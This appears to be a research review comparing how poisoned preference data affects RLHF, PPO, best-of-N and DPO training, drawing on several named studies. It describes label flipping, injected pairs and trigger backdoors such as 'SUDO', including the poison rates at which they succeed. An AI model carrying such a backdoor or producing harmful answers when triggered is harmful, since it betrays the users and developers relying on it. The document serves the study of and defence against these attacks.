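# How well small-scale RLHF and DPO experiments predict the effect of poisoned preference data in production training

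## How preference training works and how studies poison it

Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model using comparisons between replies. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and many thousands of these judgements train the model towards the kind of answers people prefer. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons often come from hired annotators or public datasets, so an attacker can add false ones by working as an annotator or by editing a dataset before others download it. This attack is called preference poisoning.

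Researchers have studied preference poisoning on open models, nearly all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, using public datasets and short training runs. Their work has produced contradictory claims about whether reinforcement learning weakens or strengthens the effect of poisoned labels. It has also produced the claim that direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method without reinforcement learning, is more vulnerable to poisoning than RLHF. Whether any of these claims holds for a commercial assistant depends on the details of its training.

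### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes two replies to the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's locked shed?" Reply A suggests asking the neighbour for the key, and reply B explains how to force the padlock. An annotator judging harmlessness marks A as chosen and B as rejected. The prompt and the two labelled replies make up a preference pair.

Before using the preference pairs, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model practises predicting example replies word by word. A pretrained model is bad at holding a conversation, and SFT teaches it the format. In several poisoning studies, the example replies are the chosen halves of the preference pairs, so the model would practise on the shed prompt followed by reply A. Later training updates one copy of the SFT model, called the policy, and discourages it from moving too far from a second,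 frozen copy, called the reference model.

Classic RLHF next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number as a score. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs this score. Training on the shed pair pushes A's score above B's. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 0 are equivalent to 102 and 100.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm here, the policy now writes its own reply to the shed prompt, and this reply may be neither A nor B. The reward model scores the reply, and PPO changes the policy's weights to make replies that score higher than expected more probable, while a penalty discourages drift from the reference model. No human looks at the new replies, so a false label can influence this stage only through the scores it has distorted.

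Best-of-N is a cruder method in which the policy writes N replies to the shed prompt, the reward model scores them all, and developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring one, as in SFT. They can repeat the process with the updated policy.

DPO trains the policy directly on the text of A and B from the dataset. It raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the reference model. It uses no reward model and samples no responses from the policy during training.

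### The objective, its optimum and the DPO loss

Reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen reply, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The probability that an annotator picks $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

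With scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, the formula gives A a chance of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy $\pi$ then has to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

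$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that distance. Without the penalty, the policy tends to end up producing nonsense that scores well.

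This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each reply by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the SFT model can give only two answers to the shed prompt, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and let $\beta = 1$. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 0, the probability of A rises to about 0.92. If poison swaps the rewards, the probability of B rises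 to about 0.83 instead.

DPO runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible reply, is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains contains only the policy $\pi_\theta$, with trainable parameters $\theta$, and the reference model:

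$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the policy's preference margin. For the clean shed example at its optimum, the margin is $\log(0.917/0.6) - \log(0.083/0.4) = 2$, which equals the gap between the two rewards.

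A false label enters the reward model's loss and the DPO loss in the same way. Both losses weight each pair's gradient by the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. If the model favours the better response in a shed pair by a gap of 2, the pair has a weight of $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ when labelled correctly and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ when its labels are swapped.

Exact optimisation brings PPO and DPO to the same policy $\pi^*$ if they use the same preferences, reference model and $\beta$, and their networks are flexible enough to represent that policy. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) notes this equivalence while arguing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to selected poison. The equivalence doesn't cover best-of-N, because the plain version has no $\beta$. So if either PPO or DPO proves more fragile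 under matched conditions, the cause must be something this derivation leaves out.

There are four possible reasons. First, data is finite, so a dataset may contain the shed prompt only once, with a single label. The loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum. Second, PPO and best-of-N depend on sampling and can reward only what the policy writes. If the SFT model produces an answer like B once in a thousand attempts, 32 samples will contain one for about 3% of such prompts, whereas DPO gets B from the dataset every time. Third, the methods generalise differently. A reward model has to extend its scores from A and B to new replies, while a DPO policy has to apply what it learned from two fixed texts to its own writing. Fourth, training may stop early, often after one pass through the data.

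### How an attacker alters the pairs

The simplest attack is label flipping, which swaps the chosen and rejected replies in an existing pair. For example, the attacker marks the padlock instructions as the better answer without changing any text. An attacker with more access can inject new pairs by writing replies and adding them to the dataset with preference labels. The poison rate is the share of pairs the attacker altered or added.

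Flipping can be random or selective. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a model write longer answers without making it less safe. They kept pairs in which annotators had rejected the longer reply, discarded those whose replies a clean reward model scored far apart on safety, and flipped the pairs with the largest difference in length. Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted harmful output and selected pairs in nearly the opposite way. They first trained a clean DPO policy, then flipped the pairs on which it had the highest margins, where a reversed label produces the largest error.

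Injection allows finer control over content. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention an entity such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer with a chosen sentiment. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to rewrite the preferred replies to include the mention. For the shed prompt, reply A might now suggest bringing the neighbour a refreshing Coca-Cola. Most injected pairs rank such a reply above the originally rejected one. Others rank it above a reply that disparages the drink, or rank the originally rejected reply above the disparaging one, so that the reward model learns the sentiment as well as the name.

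Many attacks also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string or pattern, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) appended "SUDO" to harmful prompts and flipped the labels, aiming to make "SUDO" unlock harmful answers to any request. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers 22 models, uses the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as its trigger.

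This attack is more realistic when annotators write the prompts themselves. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can usually change only the ranking, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call backdoors less practical for the same reason. Rando and Tramèr point to a precedent in the data collection for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison dataset, where the same annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the replies. In their own backdoor experiment, Wang and colleagues used a trigger that occurs naturally, questions that begin with "How". The shed prompt already begins this way, so nobody would need to alter it.

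The exact optimum is a poor guide to practice when the poison uses a trigger. Suppose first that there is no trigger, that 5% of annotators flip their labels at random, and that honest annotators would choose A 90% of the time. The observed share falls to 86% and the reward gap shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.8, so the poison weakens the preference without reversing it. But an artificial trigger such as "SUDO" occurs only in poisoned pairs, so every label on prompts that contain it is false, whether those prompts make up 5% of the data or 0.05%. An exactly optimal reward model would reverse its preferences on all of those prompts at any poison rate above zero, and an exactly optimal policy would do the same. If an experiment finds a threshold below which a backdoor fails to take hold, that threshold must therefore come from finite data, sampling, generalisation or unfinished training, and a larger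 or longer run may not have the same one.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that PPO reuses the prompts from reward model training, including those with the trigger "SUDO". If developers ran PPO on a separate set of prompts, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning, and the policy could earn no reward for responding to it. DPO has no such separation because it trains the policy directly on the poisoned pairs.

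### Where to look for the damage

A study can test for three different effects of poisoned data: changes in the reward model, in the probabilities that the policy assigns to fixed replies, or in the text that the policy generates.

Reward-model accuracy on poisoned pairs is the easiest measure to obtain. Rando and Tramèr add the trigger to about 2,200 test prompts and count how often the safe reply still gets the higher score, so a low figure means a successful attack. In their main test, Baumgärtner and colleagues instead count how often a reply with the planted mention outscores the reply that humans originally preferred, so a high figure means success. Accuracy doesn't distinguish narrow reversals from wide ones, so Rando and Tramèr also plot the size of the score gap.

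The policy's preference margin is the quantity inside the DPO loss. It can be computed for any policy that has a reference model, including one trained with PPO, and it is the nearest counterpart to a reward model's score gap. However, the margin can rise even when the policy becomes less likely to write the chosen reply. If training makes the chosen reply ten times less probable and the rejected reply a thousand times less probable, the margin rises by $\beta \log 100$. A poisoned margin therefore shows that the policy has learned a false ranking, but not whether users will ever see a poisoned reply.

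What the policy writes is what matters to users, and each study measures it differently. Rando and Tramèr generate replies to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, remove the trigger from the prompt, and score the replies with a clean reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues do much the same with 200 prompts and add GPT-4 ratings on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues compare answer lengths with those of a cleanly trained model and run a separate classifier for harmful content. Fu and colleagues measure how often the planted name appears when the trigger is present and subtract how often it appears in a clean model's output. For attacks on qualities such as helpfulness, they use the drop in a separate reward model's score.

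Baumgärtner and colleagues use the poisoned reward model to rank the replies to each prompt, then count mentions of the planted entity in the top-ranked reply. Their headline percentages therefore reflect the combined effect of the policy and the poisoned reward model. A user who received a single unranked reply might see the entity less often, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from the PPO and DPO studies.

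The reward model's behavior can also be a poor predictor of the text that the trained model generates. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the poisoned reward model, the version that most reliably scored longer replies higher led to the shortest answers after PPO. Comparing reward-model accuracy in one study with generated text in another can therefore make algorithms appear to differ when they don't.

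### The set-ups side by side

The table gives the main settings of the five studies. HH-RLHF has separate subsets for harmlessness and helpfulness. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) takes its labels from Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback scores each reply on four qualities, including honesty and truthfulness. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed.

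| Study | Policy | Reward model | Dataset | Algorithm | LoRA or full training | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 7B for PPO; 13B also tested alone | HH-RLHF, harmless subset | PPO, one epoch | Unspecified | 0.5–10% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B; 13B as a check | Started from the SFT model | PKU-SafeRLHF | PPO, one epoch | Unspecified | 5%; 1–20% in a sweep |
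| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, 11B | 3B; 770M as a check | SHP; HH-RLHF, helpful subset | Best-of-32, three rounds | Unspecified | 1% (SHP); 4.6% (HH-RLHF) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B each | None in training | HH-RLHF, harmless subset | DPO, results for epochs 2–5 | LoRA, rank 8 | 0.1–5% with trigger |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | None in training | HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback | DPO, one epoch | LoRA, rank 16 | 3% (HH-RLHF); 5% (UltraFeedback) |

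"Unspecified" means the set-up description mentions neither LoRA nor full training. Both PPO studies build on the same open-source code, Safe-RLHF, so a quirk of that implementation could affect both.

The same poison rate can mean different numbers of poisoned pairs. Five percent of the harmless subset of HH-RLHF, which has 42,537 pairs, is about 2,100 pairs, while five percent of PKU-SafeRLHF is about 16,500. The studies also differ in whether they poison the SFT data. Baumgärtner and colleagues added their planted replies to both the SFT and preference data. For SHP, 5.1% of the SFT examples and 1% of the preference pairs contained them. Rando and Tramèr also used poisoned data for SFT, for simplicity, but report that their attack works without doing so. Wang and colleagues used a separate instruction dataset for SFT, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only the preference stage. A policy trained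 on the attacker's replies during SFT is more likely to generate them when reinforcement learning begins, so the reward model has more of them to reward.

The studies that come closest to a matched comparison of PPO and DPO are Rando and Tramèr and Pathmanathan and colleagues, which use the same dataset, 7B Llama 2 model and basic trigger attack. They still differ in the number of training passes, and Rando and Tramèr's PPO objective has an extra term that rewards fidelity to pretraining text. The other studies in the table differ from one another in almost every column.

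A production pipeline may differ from these experiments in every column of the table, and in ways the table omits, such as how developers screen annotators or whether the replies being compared come from the model in training. Some of those differences would only change how much data an attacker must poison, for example 2% of the pairs instead of 5%. Others could reverse a result, so that the algorithm that was more robust in the experiment is more vulnerable in production. Predicting the effect of poisoning in production therefore requires knowing which settings could reverse a finding if developers changed them to production values.

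## The case that reinforcement learning weakens poisoned labels

The main evidence that reinforcement learning weakens poisoned labels is the "SUDO" experiment, which Rando and Tramèr presented at ICLR 2024. A few hundred false labels were enough to corrupt their reward models, but the policies trained against those reward models stayed safe until about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, roughly ten times as many. If that gap is a general property of RLHF, production systems have some protection against poisoning even without a deliberate defense.

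### A few hundred labels corrupt the reward model

Rando and Tramèr poisoned randomly chosen preference pairs and trained 7B and 13B reward models at six poison rates. The poison did not visibly reduce accuracy on prompts without the trigger. The poisoned 7B models ranked between 74.0% and 74.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 73.1% for a clean model, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would not notice the poisoning.

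The table shows how often each reward model still gave the safer reply the higher score when the trigger was present. Accuracy collapsed. In one variant of the attack, Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the pairs with the widest safety gap, as scored by a clean reward model, and in another they poisoned only conversations about murder.

| Poison rate | 7B, random pairs | 7B, widest safety gap | 7B, murder only | 13B, random pairs |
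|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

A 7B model that reversed all its clean judgements would score 26.7%. By that measure, 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) take the model about two thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and 5% takes it nearly all the way. The fall from 75% to 44% at 0.5% in the paper's introduction matches the average across the two model sizes.

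Results followed similar trends with six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) also found reward models easy to corrupt. It tested attacks in autonomous control, recommendation and text, and the most extreme case reached a 100% success rate with 0.3% of the data poisoned.

### The policy holds out until 5%

Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO for one epoch against the poisoned 7B reward models, with 7B and 13B policies. One test prompt is a question about whether to run over a person who is standing in front of the car and won't move. With "SUDO" appended and 4% poison, the 7B policy's reply was "Please don't do this" and the 13B policy's was a request for the question. At 5%, the 13B policy's reply was yes, and at 10% both replies were yes. Across the 224 test prompts, scores from a clean reward model showed the backdoor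 emerging at 5% for both sizes and growing stronger at 10%. The average score for replies to prompts without the trigger stayed the same throughout.

The comparison between poisoning rates of 4% and 5% is better evidence that PPO filters out poison than the result at 0.5%. At 0.5%, the reward model still scored the safer reply higher in 42.5% of triggered pairs, so it gave the policy a mixed signal, and any training method might have failed to pick up the backdoor. At 4%, the reward model did so in only 30.4% of pairs, close to the 28.2% at 5%, but the policy still didn't learn the backdoor.

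However, when Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on data with 5% and 10% poison, the trigger unlocked harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts after PPO but not after SFT alone. They conclude that PPO makes a small attack harder to plant but lets a successful one work on any request.

### Four variations at 3% poison

The basic attack fails at 3%, so Rando and Tramèr used that rate to test what would help it.

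They first suspected that training only for harmlessness had taught the policy to avoid answering at all, which would hide a backdoor. Adding the helpfulness data to both reward model training and PPO made no difference.

At a 3% poison rate, a second epoch of PPO made the attack succeed, though the backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. The counts seem to support them, since two passes over 1,276 poisoned prompts make 2,552 exposures, more than the 2,127 in one pass at 5%. But the two runs also used different reward models. Accuracy on triggered pairs was 38.2% for the model trained at 3% and 28.2% for the one trained at 5%, so each exposure at 3% pushed the policy less strongly towards harm. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the rate from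 that of a less thoroughly poisoned reward model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports contrary evidence from pretraining, where roughly the same number of poisoned batches planted a backdoor in a model however much clean data it had already seen.

Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but the resulting backdoor was effective mainly on that topic. The murder-only reward model had an accuracy of 30.2% on triggered prompts from the whole test set, so its reversal had spread well beyond murder, while the policy's had not. The trigger appeared only in murder prompts during PPO, and the policy seems to have learned the behaviour only for that topic.

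The last variation poisoned the most harmful conversations. At a 3% poisoning rate, this choice lowered the reward model's accuracy to 29.0%, from 38.2%. For the policy, Rando and Tramèr describe the selection as the most harmful conversations about murder, and in the text they state a conclusion only about the topic-specific attack as a whole.

### Why PPO might block a small attack

Poisoning the comparisons used for PPO gives an attacker much less control than poisoning SFT data. With SFT, the attacker writes the text that the model learns to imitate, whereas PPO can reward only what the policy itself writes. If the policy answers a prompt about a padlocked shed by suggesting that the user talk to the neighbour, the high score that the reward model would give to instructions for opening the padlock has no effect.

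Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the policy's replies to triggered prompts are harmful at the start and that PPO samples one reply per prompt. With 0.5% poison, there are 212 triggered prompts, so one epoch yields about 2 harmful replies to reward, with a 12% chance of yielding none. With 5% poison, there are 2,127 triggered prompts and about 21 such replies. Rando and Tramèr make this point qualitatively, arguing that more poison makes the reward model more confident and also gives the policy more prompts on which harmful replies earn a high reward, which helps exploration.

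The count of rewarded replies rises in proportion to the poison rate, so it doesn't by itself explain why the backdoor appears so suddenly. Feedback can. Each rewarded reply makes the next one more likely, and a simple model shows the effect. Let the policy choose between one safe and one harmful reply to triggered prompts, with probability $p$ of choosing the harmful one. Let $\Delta$ be the harmful reply's advantage in reward and $\eta$ the learning rate. Under plain policy-gradient training, a simpler relative of PPO, each triggered prompt raises the log-odds of the harmful reply by $\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)$ on average. Treating training as continuous, the number of triggered prompts needed to bring $p$ from a starting value $p_0$ to one half is

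$$n = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For $p_0 = 0.01$, the bracket equals about 108. If 5% poison supplies exactly enough prompts to bring the share of harmful replies to one half by the end of the epoch, then with the same reward gap the share would be only about 6% at 4% poison and about 99% at 10% poison. There therefore appears to be a threshold between 4% and 5% poison, even though the learning process is smooth.

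By the same formula, if the policy starts with 2% harmful replies instead of 1%, the bracket falls to about 57, and the poison rate needed to reach one half drops from 5% to about 2.6%. A larger reward gap, more samples per prompt or a longer run would also lower that rate. The formula leaves out the KL penalty, the pull of the clean prompts and PPO's own limits on the size of each update, so its numbers are not predictions. Still, if limited sampling protects the policy, the 5% figure depends on how often this particular language model wrote something harmful.

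Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate a few malicious labels because it already tolerates a good deal of ordinary disagreement between annotators. Their experiments don't test either explanation directly. They did not vary the number of samples per prompt or report how often the policy wrote harmful replies early in training.

### From one threshold to a claim about RLHF

Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF "might be inherently robust" to small amounts of poisoned data. *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors triggered by emotional language, cites the same experiment as a warning, listing it among results showing that as little as 1–5% poisoned data is enough to steer a model. The two interpretations differ on whether 5% is a large share of the data.

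The experiment shows that one attack failed below 5% contamination in one pipeline. Robustness is a broader claim because it covers attacks nobody has tried. Rando and Tramèr's basic attacker flips random pairs and knows nothing about the model. In their variations, the threshold fell to 3% when the attacker had a narrower aim, and also when the developer trained for longer. The 5% threshold is therefore better read as an upper limit on what an attacker needs in this setting than as a safe level.

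Some of their other assumptions favour the attacker, such as that PPO reuses prompts and that nobody checks for malicious labels. If either assumption were false, the attack would probably need more poison or fail. They also note that the replies in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's models rather than the ones they were training. The attack might behave differently, they add, if annotators compared fresh replies from the model itself, which could help either the attacker or the defender.

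A separate doubt is that some of the apparent robustness might come from a failure in the PPO training that a commercial developer would fix. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF a brittle process and report that some of their models produced empty, repetitive or uninformative text even after they tuned the KL penalty and the length of training. In their appendix, the clean 7B policy answered six of eight randomly chosen prompts with "Sorry, what?" At 10% poison, the 7B policy answered most of the same prompts, without the trigger, with three dots. If a policy settles early on a stock phrase, it stops writing the harmful replies that a poisoned reward model could reward. The helpfulness variation was meant to address this worry, and it changed nothing. That counts against the idea, but Rando and Tramèr don't say whether the added data stopped the stock replies.

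It is also unclear how stable the threshold is. Rando and Tramèr mention no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, and give no success rate for the policy. They infer from plots of reward scores that the backdoor emerges at 5%. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs, and they should vary more than usual when lucky early samples reinforce themselves. A second run could plausibly produce the backdoor at 4%, or fail to produce it at 5%.

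*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find hidden triggers, which is the nearest thing to a set of repeated runs. The organisers trained five 7B Llama 2 models with the same PPO method and dataset, each with its own trigger, and poisoned 25% of the data "to ensure strong backdoors". All five backdoors worked, but adding the trigger lowered the average score from the clean reward model by 7.6 points in the weakest case and 14.9 in the strongest. The triggers differed, so the spread can't be attributed to chance alone, but it shows that runs with the same poison rate can produce backdoors of quite different strength, even far above the threshold.

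### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the original PPO runs with new seeds. Baumann's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* extends the attack to DPO and other alignment methods. The closest later test is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same harmless subset as the original runs, flipped the labels on triggered prompts and ran one epoch of PPO. It used newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games."

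PPO looked even more robust in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments than in Rando and Tramèr's. When Sanderson and colleagues left the SFT data clean and poisoned 5% of the preference pairs, the attack had almost no effect. According to the caption, this result is for Qwen3 1.7B, which resisted every PPO attack they tried, but separate runs on Llama 3 8B show the same pattern. Rando and Tramèr saw a backdoor at 5%. They had also poisoned the SFT data, but they say the attack works without this step, so the two studies disagree about what 5% poison does to a policy that starts clean. Sanderson and colleagues trained PPO with LoRA and a fairly strong KL coefficient of 0.3, and their SFT data included 4,500 examples about harmful requests, nearly all of them refusals. Any of these choices could explain the difference.

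The result changed once they also poisoned the SFT data. On Llama 3 8B, replacing 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, with harmful answers to triggered prompts and poisoning 5% of the preference data was enough to produce a clear gap between the scores of replies with and without the trigger. The sampling argument predicts this result. A policy trained on a few harmful answers after the trigger will sometimes write one, which the poisoned reward model can then reward. A test that poisons only the comparisons can therefore badly underestimate the risk to a pipeline whose SFT data is just as open to attack.

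Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether clean PPO could remove an existing backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the refusals gave the SFT model an attack success rate above 90% on harmful requests it had not seen in training. After PPO with a clean reward model, the rate was close to zero. This is probably the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning weakens poison, but clean DPO had the same effect, so the cause may be the clean safety data and not reinforcement learning. The backdoor also persisted in the larger models when the reward model was poisoned, which suggests to Sanderson and colleagues that clean training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it.

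The SFT result also conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's finding that SFT alone could not create a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts. They credited PPO with making the backdoor universal, but Sanderson and colleagues got one that generalised to new harmful requests from 90 SFT examples. Their poisoned examples gave full harmful answers against a background of consistent refusals, a much sharper contrast than HH-RLHF offers, so the earlier finding may be due more to that dataset than to SFT.

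Reinforcement learning doesn't remove a backdoor if the reward takes no account of the harmful behaviour. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) started with a tool-using model that had learned a backdoor from SFT data with 5% poison. The researchers trained it for one epoch on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. The completion rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, and the backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.7%. The run was much shorter than the PPO experiments, so this isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. But the reward also didn't push the model to lose the backdoor, because it could complete tasks and keep it. The harmlessness reward in Sanderson and colleagues' clean runs, by contrast, penalised the attacker's behaviour directly,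 even though the trigger never appeared.

Models trained with DPO can also show a gap between what they have learned to prefer and what they write. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that after DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% poison, two models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred reply on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but produced the attacker's behaviour much less consistently on new prompts. DPO uses neither a reward model nor sampling, so part of the gap that Rando and Tramèr found may come from the difference between ranking two finished replies and writing a new one, rather than from reinforcement learning.

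## The case that reinforcement learning strengthens poisoned behaviour

The evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens poisoned behaviour comes mainly from best-of-N training. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that, over three rounds, the share of a model's replies mentioning a brand or cause chosen by the attacker rose from a few percent to nearly all. In two studies with PPO, poisoning the reward model also affected what the policy wrote. However, Rando and Tramèr's policies stayed safe even at poison rates high enough to reverse most of their reward model's judgements.

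### Eighteen successes in 24 attempts

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets: Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, refugees, the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood and the anti-fascist movement Antifa. They tried to make their policy, Google's FLAN-T5, praise each target in one run and criticise it in another. They did this with both the SHP and HH-RLHF datasets, which gave 24 cases.

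The attack has no trigger, so the attacker wants the target mentioned in every reply, even where it is irrelevant. One injected reply gives advice on avoiding wrinkles and ends with the claim that Coca-Cola has been "preventing serious thirst for over 130 years".

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of replies mentioning the target with the intended sentiment rose over the three rounds of best-of-32 and ended at 10% or more.

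By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. All six attempts to plant praise on HH-RLHF ended above 99%. On SHP, Baumgärtner and colleagues count four of the six at 95% or more, although Shell reaches 95% only if mentions with the wrong sentiment are included. In 16 of the 24 cases, the first round at least doubled the share. Criticism was harder to plant than praise; the best attempt reached 75.2%, and five ended at 3% or less.

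The table shows seven of the cases. High reward-model accuracy here means the poisoned reward model usually favoured the planted mention. The remaining columns give the percentage of replies that contain the intended mention.

| Target, sentiment and dataset | Reward-model accuracy | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, positive, SHP | 94.6% | 29.8 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
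| Refugees, positive, HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Planned Parenthood, negative, HH-RLHF | 91.9% | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |
| Coca-Cola, negative, HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Coca-Cola, positive, SHP | 94.0% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Shell, negative, SHP | 91.6% | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Pfizer, negative, HH-RLHF | 77.1% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Best-of-N usually amplified the poison in these experiments, but it sometimes reduced it. Training against a poisoned reward model left fewer hostile mentions of Shell than SFT had produced, and the same happened with criticism of Coca-Cola and Planned Parenthood on SHP.

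### How best-of-32 multiplies a rare reply

Suppose the policy mentions the target in a share $q$ of its replies, and the reward model always scores such a reply above the others. Best-of-32 then selects a mention whenever at least one of the 32 samples contains one, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

For $q = 1\%$ this is 27.5%, and for $q = 5.3\%$ it is 82.5%. If the policy then learns to reproduce the selected share exactly, the next round starts from that share. Two rounds would take a policy from 1% to over 99.9%, and three rounds would have the same effect as picking the best of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ samples.

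Observed growth was much slower than the formula predicts. On HH-RLHF, praise for refugees rose from 3.1% to 20.2% after one round, compared with a predicted 63%. This is probably mainly because the reward model didn't always score responses with the mention higher.

A preference that looks strong in pairwise comparisons can be too weak for best-of-32 sampling, where a reply must outscore 31 others to be selected. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's replies that a given reply outscores. Best-of-$N$ selects that reply $N u^{N-1}$ times as often as the policy writes it. With 32 samples, a reply at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times more common, and the break-even point is near the 89th percentile. If a poisoned reward model scored every reply mentioning Shell above only 80% of other replies, best-of-32 would make those mentions about thirty times rarer.

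Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, but their formula holds for any behaviour and any reward model. The change in how often the behaviour occurs equals $N$ times the covariance, across the starting policy's replies, between the behaviour and $u^{N-1}$. The change therefore depends on whether the behaviour is overrepresented among the very highest-scoring replies, and the average score can be a misleading guide to that.

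### Two thresholds that are weaker than they look

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when the SFT model mentioned the target with the right sentiment in more than 5.3% of its samples. They also found that, with one exception, no attack succeeded when the reward model's accuracy was below 82.8%. The exception, criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, reached 11.2% with a reward model accuracy of 71.4%.

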